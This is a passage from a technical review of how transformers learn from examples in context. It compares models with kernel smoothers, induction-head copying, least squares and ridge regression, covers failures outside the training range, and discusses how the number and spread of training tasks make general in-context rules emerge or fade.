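Further training can change these tendencies. When Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3 on smooth functions, its errors on new smooth functions moved closer to the reference. After supervised fine-tuning, its predictions on rough functions tended to become less probable under the kernels tested. The single attention head in Collins and colleagues' study also adapted to how quickly its training functions varied, but a model that fits curves could adapt too.

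Qwen-3's success is not typical of language models, so it is too early to claim that they generally behave like Gaussian process regression. In the same test with one input variable, the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, only occasionally did better than copying the nearest example. The Mistral models did very badly, and the one with 24 billion parameters was much worse than the one with 7 billion.

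### Copying and induction heads

When a smoother's bandwidth is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the most similar example, and the prediction copies that example's output. Language models contain attention heads that work similarly, called induction heads. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. For example, after one mention of Ada Lovelace, a second *Ada* makes *Lovelace* more likely.

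Induction takes two layers. A head in the earlier layer adds information to each position about the token before it. The induction head, in the later layer, attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. In a kernel smoother's terms, the preceding tokens are the inputs and the tokens that follow them are the outputs.

Researchers on both sides have used induction heads as an example. Liu and colleagues note that work on gradient descent in transformers treats induction heads as a special case of gradient descent. They propose a "dispersive" induction head, which would also raise the probability of tokens similar to the one it copies, over a range that narrows as the context grows. Such a head would explain the kernel-like estimates in their experiments, but they have not located one in a model.

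Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, studied copying in models trained to forecast time series. They built on an earlier observation about Chronos, a transformer that turns numerical values into tokens and predicts them as a language model predicts words. Chronos often finds an earlier stretch of the series that resembles the latest values, then repeats what came after it. Zhang and Gilpin turned this strategy into a simple algorithm with no training:

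1. Take the last few values of the series.
2. Find the earlier stretch of the same length that is closest to them.
3. Copy the values that followed it as the forecast.

They prove that this is the limit of a kernel smoother over stretches of the series as the bandwidth goes to zero.

The main test used 135 chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Given 512 values, each method had to forecast the next 300. Plain copying was more accurate than all six pre-trained models and needed about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did. It also did well on data from other sources. The table shows the mean absolute error over 50 steps:

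| Data | Copying | Chronos | Best of the other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated turbulence | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.382 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.684 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.196 |
| Simulated oscillators | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.004 |

These scores show that the models leave useful information in the context unused, but not that they all copy. The evidence of copying is mainly about Chronos. Several other models, including TimesFM and Time-MoE, drifted towards the average of the series instead. A smoother with a very large bandwidth would also do that, but Zhang and Gilpin attribute the drift in these two models to training on squared error. Once a model can no longer predict the details, the average has the lowest expected squared error whatever method the model uses, so the drift is not evidence of smoothing.

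Chronos did better than copying when the context was short, possibly because, as Zhang and Gilpin note, it is good at continuing a local trend. Continuing a trend can produce values outside the range of the context, which copying and smoothing cannot do. So even the model that most clearly copies seems to use at least one other method.

Copying may also explain why language models forecast better with longer contexts. Other researchers had found that the error falls as a power of the context length. Zhang and Gilpin showed that copying produces the same pattern, because a longer context contains closer matches. If the system's states fill a region of dimension d, the distance to the closest match shrinks as L^(−1/d), where L is the context length. In two dimensions, a context four times as long halves the distance. Across the chaotic systems, the observed rates of improvement had a rank correlation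 of about 0.85 with the predicted rates. But a similar law holds for a classical forecasting method that fits a straight line to the nearest matches, so the pattern doesn't show that a language model is copying.

Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads together could match a whole stretch of values instead of a single token. Heads formed during training on text could then help with forecasting, which would help explain why language models can forecast time series without further training. The conjecture is reasonable, but they base it on the similarity between the two kinds of copying, not on an examination of the heads in Chronos.

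### Queries close to the examples

These experiments support a limited version of the smoothing account on familiar kinds of input. A similarity-weighted average approximates the predictions of several models fairly well, provided that the similarity comes from the model's own internal vectors or that the kernel can change with the context. The effects of example order and random labels are evidence against a plain vote, even on familiar tasks. The conditions on the approximation also limit its use on other inputs, because a kernel fitted to a model's behaviour on one set of prompts does not determine its behaviour on very different ones.

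These experiments hardly tested extrapolation. GPT-J's task had only two possible labels, so no query could require an output beyond those in the prompt. Liu and colleagues' task had no query whose distance from the examples could vary. Akata and colleagues drew the queries from the same range as the examples. A chaotic system keeps returning close to its earlier states, so a long context usually contains a good match.

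Moving the query to 60 in Akata and colleagues' experiment would make the candidates' predictions differ. A kernel smoother with a moderate bandwidth would predict roughly the outputs for inputs near 29, Gaussian process regression with any of the four kernels would predict a value close to zero, and a fitted line or polynomial would continue its trend. Testing a language model on very large inputs is therefore more informative.

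A model may also change its method when the prompt changes, as Chronos seems to do when the context is short. So if a model acts as a kernel smoother on familiar examples, that is weak evidence that it will do the same on unfamiliar ones.

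## Inputs and scales outside the training range

Early experiments suggested that transformers had learned a procedure close to least squares. Garg and colleagues trained a network on linear functions of 20-dimensional inputs, then tested it on several kinds of unfamiliar prompt without retraining it.

One test added noise to the outputs in the context. For most prompt lengths, the network's error closely followed that of least squares, including its characteristic temporary rise when there are about as many examples as unknown weights. Matching this flaw is better evidence that the network uses a similar method than matching accurate predictions would be. The rise occurs because the fitted rule reproduces the noise exactly. Ridge regression would largely avoid it, but the network was trained on noiseless data, where ridge regression has no advantage.

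When all the context inputs had the same pattern of signs and the query's signs were random, the error after 40 examples was 0.004, which is low but about seven times the error on ordinary prompts. The network also handled queries between a sixteenth of and twice their usual length, and its error grew slowly beyond that.

The network performed less well on skewed inputs. Garg and colleagues made the variance in the i-th direction proportional to 1/i², so it was about 12.5 in the widest direction and 0.03 in the narrowest. The network matched least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving. Larger networks generally did better on both the skewed inputs and the mismatched signs.

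These tests mostly kept the numbers close to the size seen in training. The skewed inputs had the same average squared length as the training inputs, and the noise added only about 5% to the variance of the outputs. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) reports that when all the inputs in a prompt, including the query, were rescaled, a transformer coped to some extent with inputs between a third and twice their usual size, but not with much larger ones. The ideal Bayesian predictor for the same task was less sensitive to scale.

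### Changed input covariance

Zhang and colleagues proved that a trained single layer of linear attention tolerates task shifts and query shifts but fails when the covariance of the inputs changes. Training fixes the layer's step sizes, so inputs with four times the usual variance give a slope about four times too steep.

Zhang and colleagues proved that training on prompts with many different covariances does not fix the problem for a single layer. Training still finds the weights with the lowest possible error, but no single step size suits both a variance of 1 and a variance of 4. Large non-linear transformers were more robust in their experiments, which makes sense because a deeper network can estimate the covariance from the prompt before using it.

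*Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) applies a version of the remedy to a full transformer. Each training sequence had its own variance for every input coordinate, drawn at random between 0 and 2. The paper reports that this helped the transformer handle changed inputs, in tests that included a variance of 4 in every direction.

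### Steeper lines

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, changed the scale much further. They trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials of one variable, with a separate network for each degree from 1 to 6, and drew all inputs and coefficients uniformly from [−1, 1]. At test time they shifted the task by drawing coefficients from [−σ, σ], with σ as large as 10, while keeping the inputs in [−1, 1].

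The data have no noise, so least squares with the right degree stays exact at every σ. For straight lines, Naim and colleagues also tested a Gaussian kernel smoother with a bandwidth they fixed in advance.

Squared errors grow with the outputs, so a fair comparison divides them by the average squared output. For a line a + bx, the average of a² is σ²/3 and the average of b²x² is σ²/9, which add up to 4σ²/9. The relative errors below come from dividing by that number:

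| Largest coefficient, σ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, squared error | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| Smoother, squared error | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 1.14 | 2.75 |
| Transformer, relative error | 0.002% | 2% | 16% | 39% | 48% | 61% |
| Smoother, relative error | 5% | 5% | 7% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

The smoother is mediocre everywhere. Naim and colleagues write that kernel methods degrade smoothly as the lines become steeper than the familiar ones, but in relative terms the smoother hardly degrades, as scale equivariance implies. The transformer is far more accurate than the smoother at σ = 1, still more accurate at σ = 2, and less accurate from σ = 3 onwards. The results for the higher degrees were similar.

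Naim and colleagues also tested scale equivariance directly by multiplying all the outputs in prompts from the training distribution by a factor and measuring how much the predictions grew. Predictions from least squares and kernel ridge regression grew by the same factor, but the transformer's grew by much less. This rules out a kernel smoother, least squares and a gradient step from zero, all of which are scale equivariant.

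Two other predictors are worth comparing with the transformer. The first finds the correct line but cuts its answers off at ±2, the largest output that was possible in training. The second is the training-task average, which can only choose among lines with coefficients between −1 and 1. Their expected squared errors follow from the set-up, assuming many examples for the training-task average:

| Largest coefficient, σ | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
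|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| Correct line, cut off at ±2 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 3.47 | 9.84 | 25.96 |
| Training-task average | 0.22 | 1.19 | 5.69 | 13.71 | 32.40 |

The transformer does better than the training-task average at every σ, so it must handle some lines steeper than those it trained on. Its errors are closer to those of the cut-off rule. These averages are only suggestive, because different predictors can have the same average error. A better test would use steep lines with queries at which the correct answer is small. The cut-off rule would get these right, unlike a network that had failed to infer the line.

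### Why removing the suspected causes did not help

Naim and colleagues suspected two parts of the architecture, one of which is the layer normalisation that a standard transformer applies just before it reads off its answer. Normalisation limits the length of a vector, which also limits any number read off it. They proved that such a network has a largest possible prediction, whatever the prompt. In their experiments, predictions for very large queries levelled off at fixed values.

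Removing the final normalisation from a trained network raised the squared error to 434 even on familiar prompts, but this means little because the read-out had only ever received normalised vectors. A fairer test is to train a new network without the final normalisation. This new network was just as accurate as the original on familiar prompts, but its error at σ = 10 was 36, somewhat worse than the original's, and it was not scale equivariant either.

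Naim and colleagues conclude that the network is not merely clipping a correct internal rule. This is too strong, because removing the final normalisation does not remove every limit. Each attention and feed-forward layer in the network also begins by normalising its input, which limits what the layer can add to the residual stream. At the query's position, the only part of the stream without a limit is the query's own embedding. Without the final normalisation, the prediction for a query x therefore has the form

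cx + (a bounded term)

where training fixes c. For queries between −1 and 1, this has a maximum too, however large the outputs in the context are. For very large x, the prediction has an overall slope of c, which cannot depend on the examples. So a network of this design cannot carry out least squares at every scale, with or without the final normalisation.

This argument does not explain why the predictions fall behind so early. Suitable weights could allow outputs in the thousands, but training never rewarded an output above 2. Training on a wider range moved the point of failure. A network trained with inputs and coefficients up to 5 had a relative error of 0.3% at σ = 5 and 3.6% at σ = 10.

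A network trained on a range of ±100 had squared errors above 2,000 on test lines whose outputs never exceeded 20. That is only about 0.02% of the average squared output in its training data, which was about 11 million. Training on squared error does little to make a network precise on small outputs when most outputs are huge.

The other suspected cause was attention. Naim and colleagues measured how many tokens a head effectively uses as 1/Σᵢ aᵢ², where the aᵢ are its attention weights. This equals the number of tokens if the weights are equal, and 1 if a single token gets all the weight. When they drew the query from a range nine times wider than in training and left the context unchanged, the first-layer average fell to about 1.8.

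For a distant query, a kernel smoother's weights would also concentrate, in its case on the nearest example, but the network's heads may be doing something else. Naim and colleagues proved that in a simplified layer without normalisation, as the query grows, a head typically ends up attending either to the query itself or to the most extreme number in the context, whether an input or an output.

Flattening the attention weights did not fix the problem, either in a trained network or throughout the training of a new one. Linear attention and three other alternatives to softmax failed in much the same way. However, these tests used steeper lines with familiar queries, whereas the concentration of attention was measured on distant queries. The tests are good evidence that sharp attention does not cause the failure on steep lines, but they do not show whether it causes failures on distant queries.

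Three further experiments suggest a broader cause than either suspect:

- A network with no attention and no normalisation, which averages a learned summary of each example, had a relative error of 94% at σ = 10.
- A transformer trained on inputs between 0 and 1 also failed on inputs between −1 and 0, although these are no larger in size.
- A hybrid, in which a transformer computes features of the inputs and a built-in ridge regression fits them to the outputs, had a relative error of about 0.2% at both σ = 1 and σ = 10.

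The hybrid succeeds, as expected, because its built-in fit makes it scale equivariant. Rescaling each prompt's outputs to a standard size, then scaling the prediction back, also makes an ordinary transformer scale equivariant. Naim and colleagues found that this reduced the error on very steep lines but raised it to 0.10 at σ = 1, more than a fifth of the average squared output. The simplest explanation for all these results is that training constrains a flexible network only within the range of the training data, so outside that range the network follows a rule only if its design forces it to.

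### Training a network to run gradient descent

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, set a stricter standard, under which a real numerical algorithm can be made as accurate as the computer's arithmetic allows and works on any problem of the right type. They trained transformers on noiseless least squares problems with 20 examples and five unknown weights. At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding steps of gradient descent would, but models with 64 layers were only about as accurate as those with 32. The best squared error was about 10⁻⁸, almost a million times the error gradient descent eventually reaches.

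Liu and colleagues then multiplied the true weights by ten, which also multiplied the outputs by ten. They describe this as scaling the inputs, but the distribution of the xᵢ did not change, so it is a task shift in the terms used here. The squared error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of 10⁸. For an exact copy of gradient descent with a fixed number of steps, it would rise by a factor of 100. The same tenfold change raised the error of Naim and colleagues' network by a factor of about three million. The two networks' errors grew by such large factors partly because they were so small on familiar prompts.

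Multiplication seems to be one source of the imprecision. Gradient descent multiplies numbers that all change from prompt to prompt, and Liu and colleagues proved that a single softmax attention head cannot square its inputs exactly. Even an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply pairs of numbers had an error of about 10⁻⁶.

A network called BaseConv learned to run gradient descent, but it is not a transformer, and its task was different. BaseConv replaces attention with convolutions, which combine positions using fixed learned weights, and multiplies the results together directly. It received the examples and a current estimate of the weights, and learned to output the gradient at that estimate. An ordinary program then applied the network repeatedly, updating the estimate each time. The squared error fell to about 10⁻¹², and the loss of accuracy on larger outputs was 10,000 times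 smaller than the transformer's.

Both changes were necessary, since BaseConv did no better than a transformer when it had to learn the whole problem from final answers. But they were not always sufficient. A network with linear attention, trained on the same gradients, was as precise as BaseConv on familiar problems but did almost as badly as the transformer on unfamiliar ones, and its estimates eventually diverged. So even a network trained explicitly on each step of an algorithm may learn a version that works only on familiar numbers.

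The theory is more encouraging for simpler networks. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies a single layer of linear attention that outputs an estimate of the weights, takes it back as input and refines it. The layer can take only one gradient step if it must answer immediately, but it learns to take many when trained on each intermediate estimate. The paper proves that the trained layer recovers the weights almost exactly and generalises to some inputs outside the training distribution.

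### More iterations in training

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, found that a network can move towards a general procedure even if training rewards only the final answer. They studied a similar layer of linear attention that applies the same weights k times before answering. In training, the inputs in a prompt all had one of two variances. In the limit of very long prompts, the layer can fit both variances perfectly for any even k. Its error on prompts with those variances is then always zero, but the way it fits them depends on k.

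Suppose the two training variances are 1 and 3. With a step size of 1/2, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 1/2 for a variance of 1 and by −1/2 for a variance of 3. After two steps, it has recovered three quarters of the true weights in both cases. The trained layer in effect multiplies this result by 4/3, which is correct only for the two training variances. With a variance of 2, gradient descent is already exact after one step, so the layer overshoots by a third. After six steps, gradient descent has recovered 63/64 of the weights for both training variances, so the layer needs almost no correction and behaves almost like plain gradient descent.

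If the training variances have a midpoint of a and lie b on either side of it, the relative error for a test variance v is

(((a − v)ᵏ − bᵏ) / (aᵏ − bᵏ))²

on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. For training variances of 1 and 3, this gives:

| Variance at test | 2 iterations | 4 iterations | 6 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
| 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
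| 5 | 7.1 | 28 | 134 |

Xue and colleagues state their result for test variances below the sum of the two training variances, which is 4 here. The last row shows the same formula beyond that limit, where extra iterations make the error much larger. Gradient descent with a fixed step size has the same weakness, so the learned algorithm is general only within the range where its learned step size works.

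Their experiments suggest that something similar can happen in less artificial networks. They trained transformers that apply one block of layers repeatedly to follow a chain of four look-ups through a sequence. Accuracy on familiar sequences was close to 100% after about two repetitions of the block, but accuracy on a held-out type of sequence kept improving until about 44 repetitions.

Xue and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve polynomial equations, with different limits on how many tokens it could write before answering. Accuracy on equations stopped improving at a training limit of 256 tokens. Accuracy on mixed arithmetic, a different topic, kept rising up to a training limit of 4,096 tokens, even when every version could write that much at test time. The versions trained with tight limits had learned to answer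 with little working. This is a change of topic rather than scale, and the researchers accept that some shortcuts could survive longer training. Still, the result means that accuracy on familiar prompts is a poor guide to when a network has learned a general method.

### Language models and large numbers

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, ran a small test of extrapolation in a large language model. Each prompt gave two points on a line, with inputs between −5 and 5, and asked for the output at one input between 10 and 10,000. The prompt said that the function was linear, and the model had to answer with a number, without written reasoning. For three random lines, the predictions broadly continued each line, which a kernel smoother could not do.

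Lei and Cooper repeated the test with bell-shaped functions, again naming the type in the prompt. The model correctly predicted values close to zero for large inputs, which neither a smoother nor a fitted line would generally do. It therefore seems to use the type of function named in the prompt as well as the two points.

Other experiments in the study support this. For inputs between −5 and 5, naming the wrong type of function made language models' predictions worse. Neither account of learning from examples explains this effect of a verbal description. Some models also produced roughly straight or steadily rising patterns without any examples, and these patterns could extend to very large inputs. Part of the apparent extrapolation may therefore be a default that the model applies to any prompt about numbers, although a default alone could not match three different lines.

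The results for small networks only partly carry over to language models. The limit on the size of a prediction doesn't carry over, because it depends on reading a number directly off a vector. A language model writes its answer in digits, and a vector of limited length is enough to choose the next digit. It also receives large inputs as familiar tokens, while the small networks receive them as a single vector that is longer than usual. Naim and colleagues argue that larger networks would still have the limit, which is correct for networks that read out a number directly.

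A more important difference is that researchers know exactly which inputs and coefficients lie outside the small networks' training range. A language model was trained on many texts about straight lines and large numbers, so a query at 10,000 may not be out of distribution for it. The model's success rules out plain averaging on these prompts, but is weak evidence that it has a procedure that works beyond its training data.

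The failures apply most directly to small transformers trained from scratch as prediction tools, such as TabPFN. Naim and colleagues ran a test modelled on part of TabPFN's training data, with ten input variables and random neural networks as the functions to learn. The relative error was 23% on data like the training data, 79% when the outputs were ten times larger, and 77% when the range of the inputs was only three times wider. Rescaling each data set to a standard size would correct for a change of units, but not for a query far outside the rest of its data set.

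## Tasks outside the training set

A task can be unfamiliar even when its numbers are of ordinary size, as when a model trains on lines with a hundred different slopes and then receives a line with a new slope of similar size. The model's response depends on how many tasks the training data contained and how widely they were spread.

### Two ideal predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, limited the number of training tasks in the linear test-bed. Before training, they drew M tasks, each a list of eight weights from a standard normal distribution. They built every training prompt from one of these tasks, with new inputs and new noise. A prompt had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance σ² was 0.25.

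The ideal predictor depends on which tasks matter. For the lowest error on the M training tasks, it is the training-task average, which estimates the weights as

ŵ = Σₘ wₘ exp(−Eₘ/2σ²) / Σₘ exp(−Eₘ/2σ²), with Eₘ = Σⱼ (yⱼ − wₘ·xⱼ)²

and predicts ŵ·x for the query x. For the lowest error on new tasks from the same normal distribution, it is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance:

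ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, and y is the list of outputs. The training tasks do not appear in this formula.

The training-task average is a softmax-weighted average, like the output of an attention head. It is also a kernel smoother in the narrow sense, but it averages over training tasks instead of examples in the prompt. If w* is the least squares solution for the prompt, Eₘ equals a constant plus (wₘ − w*)ᵀXᵀX(wₘ − w*), so the weight on each training task is a Gaussian function of its distance from w*, with a bandwidth of roughly σ/√n after n examples. In effect, this predictor fits the prompt by least squares and then replaces the fit with a weighted average of the closest training tasks.

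That replacement works badly for new tasks. After 15 examples the bandwidth is only about 0.13, but two random tasks in eight dimensions are typically about 4 units apart. Even with 32,768 training tasks, the closest one to a new task is about 1 unit away.

### How many training tasks are enough

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million prompts for each number of training tasks they tested. With up to about 64 tasks, its error matched that of the training-task average, so it did very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. The training-task average also approaches ridge regression as the number of tasks grows, but much more slowly, so the transformer did far better on new tasks.

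The team then gave the network more prompts per task. With up to about 16,000 tasks, this extra training made the network specialise in those tasks. With about 33,000 tasks, it instead moved the predictions closer to ridge regression, even though the training-task average would have had a lower training error. Raventós and colleagues therefore place a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks.

The network might be unable to store thousands of tasks precisely and so blur them together, which would amount to smoothing over tasks with a wider bandwidth. To test this, the team replaced each training task in the average with a normal distribution centred on it, and chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. The transformer still did better, which is good evidence that a network trained on a moderately large number of tasks does more than average blurred copies of them.

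The threshold depends on the network. For a smaller transformer it was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and adding layers raised it, presumably because a larger network can memorise more. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single layer of linear attention needs only a small number of training tasks. Such a layer cannot compute the training-task average, so it almost has to learn something more general.

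The threshold also rose only in proportion to the number of dimensions, to about 2¹⁵ tasks for 16 dimensions and 2¹⁶ for 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the task space densely grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These figures do not transfer directly to language models because, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them.

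### Tasks from part of a sphere

The new tasks in those experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a list of ten weights whose squares sum to 1, so it can be treated as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap containing every point within an angle φ of a fixed direction. The cap covers half the sphere at φ = 90° and all of it at φ = 180°. The team trained a ten-layer transformer for each of 12 cap sizes and tested it over the entire sphere with prompts of 50 examples.

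Models trained on caps below about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks directly opposite the centre of the cap. When the outputs contained noise with a variance of 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135°. The threshold did not depend on the number of layers.

In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere's surface. But coverage cannot fully explain the threshold, which was also near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap covers 75%.

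For any cap wider than 90°, every task outside it is the negative of a task inside it. A model could therefore handle the missing tasks if reversing the signs of the outputs in the prompt reversed the sign of its prediction. Least squares, a gradient step from zero and a kernel smoother over the prompt all have this property. The model trained on a 105° cap, just below the threshold, did well inside the cap and badly outside it, so it cannot have been following any of the three consistently.

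The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks fails outside the cap, however wide the cap is. It averages tasks from the cap, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt, and gives no weight to any task outside. Its estimate therefore lies in the cap's convex hull, but not necessarily on the cap, as Goddard and colleagues say, because an average of points on a sphere can fall inside the sphere. With a 120° cap, every point in the hull is still at least 0.5 from the task opposite the cap's centre, so the squared error on that task is at least 0.25, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The same limit keeps an attention head's output within the range of its values.

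The transformers did better than this predictor on distant tasks, even with many caps narrower than 120°. They could do so only because training had not brought them to the optimum for the training tasks. In this setting, as in that of Raventós and colleagues, a model can generalise to new tasks only if it performs suboptimally on the training tasks.

Both the number of training tasks and their spread affect whether a transformer generalizes to new tasks. Goddard and colleagues varied the two together across 480 models. Models trained on few tasks failed even on new tasks from inside the cap that the training tasks were drawn from, while models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded only on new tasks inside it. Similar thresholds appeared when the outputs were class labels or came from small neural networks.

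Training on a wide spread of tasks in one region does not guarantee success on tasks in every direction. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on tasks orthogonal to all the training tasks. They suggest the transformers failed because such tasks have zero similarity to the training tasks, as measured by the dot product. A task may also be new because it uses unseen symbols, and changing the weights of a linear function does not test this.

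### Learning the general rule on the way to memorising

Turnbull and Simon propose that ridge regression is roughly a simplified version of the training-task average, and that a network learns the simplified version first. This would explain why a network might come close to ridge regression even if the training-task average is the optimum. Their evidence comes mainly from kernel machines trained on whole prompts.

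A small example shows the idea. Suppose the inputs have one dimension and the only training tasks are slopes of 1 and −1. The training-task average then estimates the slope as

tanh(S/σ²), where S = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ

For small values, tanh(u) is approximately u − u³/3. The u term gives a prediction proportional to Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢx), which is the result of one gradient step from zero. With a suitable step size, this step estimates a new slope of 0.5 correctly on average. The remaining terms pull the estimate towards 1 or −1. With 15 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the full formula estimates a slope of 0.5 as almost exactly 1.

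Turnbull and Simon extend this to many tasks and dimensions by splitting the training-task average into parts according to polynomial degree, the number of prompt values multiplied together. The even-degree parts contribute nothing. The size of each odd-degree part depends on the training tasks' cumulants, statistics of which the first four describe the mean, covariance, skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails).

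| Degree | Main new part | Highest statistic it uses | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mean training task, applied to the query | Mean | Same slope for every prompt |
| 3 | Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x) | Covariance | Approximates ridge regression |
| 5 | Products of two outputs | Skewness | Pulls towards training tasks |
| 7 | Products of three outputs | Kurtosis | Pulls towards training tasks |

A kernel machine of this type learns the parts in order of degree, because its kernel gives less weight to higher degrees and divides that weight among far more polynomials. The number of training prompts it needs to learn the degree-3 part grows as L²d², for L examples in d dimensions. Its error on new tasks is lowest when it has learned that part, and rises again with much more training as it learns the higher degrees.

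A normal (Gaussian) distribution has no cumulants beyond the covariance, so the parts that cause memorisation would vanish if the training tasks followed one exactly. A finite sample has some skewness and kurtosis by chance, and these shrink as the sample grows. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the important property of diverse training tasks is how close their distribution is to normal, and that having more tasks helps mainly by bringing it closer.

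They tested this on 12-layer transformers, each trained on a set of 256 tasks in eight dimensions. Every set had a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. One set was an ordinary random sample. The other two paired every task with its negative, which removes skewness, and they reduced the fourth cumulant to 30% of its starting value in one and almost to zero in the other. All the transformers first approached ridge regression. The transformer trained on the ordinary sample began memorising first, and the one trained on the 30% set began later. The one trained on the set with almost no fourth cumulant stayed close to ridge regression throughout training.

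The experiment is persuasive because it kept the number of tasks fixed. The best comparison is between the two symmetric sets, since the ordinary sample was also skewed. The number of tasks may still matter, because 256 randomly chosen tasks would rarely have such favorable statistics.

Another result suggests that tasks need not be Gaussian for a network to learn the general rule. A network with fixed random features learned to generalise almost perfectly from only four tasks in three dimensions, with a mean of zero and equal covariance in all directions. Those conditions put the tasks at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which is far from a Gaussian distribution. The network had not memorised them after a billion prompts. The mean and covariance were enough for it to learn the rule, and the higher-order statistics affected only how soon it would lose the rule.

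### General rules that fade

In a pattern researchers call transience, a network learns to use its prompt in a general way and then loses the ability as training continues. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reported it in a classification task. The transformers first took a query's label from the examples in the prompt, then gradually came to rely on labels stored in their weights. Their training error kept falling throughout. An earlier study missed the change because it stopped training too soon.

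The effect also occurs with natural data. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) trained BERT-style models, which fill in missing words, on ordinary text and tested whether they could identify a word's part of speech. Their accuracy with one form of learning this from context fell to chance after fairly little training.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that two-layer transformers trained on a moderate number of tasks first approach ridge regression, then move towards the training-task average. They explain this as a changing trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In the Bayesian theory they use, the penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that amount. A simple rule can therefore be favoured early and a more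 accurate but complex one later. Turnbull and Simon also hold that the general rule comes first because it is simpler, but they define simplicity by polynomial degree.

A rival account is that the change comes from separate circuits competing inside the network. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) make the most detailed case for it in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by K different Markov chains. Each chain has ten symbols, with a fixed probability of moving from any one symbol to any other.

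Gibson and colleagues traced two main circuits:

- **The general circuit** is an induction head that averages over all the earlier matches, which works for any chain.
- **The memorising circuit** averages information about neighbouring pairs of symbols into a vector that identifies the chain. The last feed-forward layer then uses that vector to retrieve the chain's probabilities.

To check the memorising circuit, the researchers took the identifying vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network's predictions then followed the first chain.

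Here the general rule is a kernel smoother over the prompt, with a bandwidth so narrow that only exact matches count. It works on new chains because averaging what followed each symbol is the right way to estimate a chain's probabilities. Smoothing is therefore different from memorising, and a smoother over the prompt can generalise well to new tasks when the query resembles something in the prompt.

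When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them and never formed the general circuit. Gibson and colleagues argue that this threshold depends on which circuit forms first, and two interventions support their argument. Slowing the learning of the general circuit, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain it was processing raised the threshold about tenfold.

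Above a second threshold of roughly 7,000 chains, the network seems to keep the general rule indefinitely. Between the two thresholds, it learns the rule and later loses it. The delay before memorisation grew so steeply with the number of chains that the fitted curve became infinite at about 7,000. This figure is an extrapolation, but a separate estimate based on the fraction of chains memorised gave about 5,000. Experiments with a simplified version of the memorising circuit suggest the limit comes mainly from the feed-forward layer that retrieves the probabilities.

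The circuits may also depend on each other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a two-layer transformer that classified images after seeing two labelled ones. During training, the network changed from the general strategy to one that copied a label from the prompt but used associations stored in the weights to choose which label. When the team replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, the network still went through the same change. The two strategies therefore share that layer, and the change happens mostly in the first layer. The team also found that the general strategy could not form quickly unless the later one developed alongside it.

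*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation, based on a simpler model instead of circuits. The model selects between a predictor based on the prompt and one based on stored information. It can learn to rely on the prompt first and later switch to the stored information as that improves.

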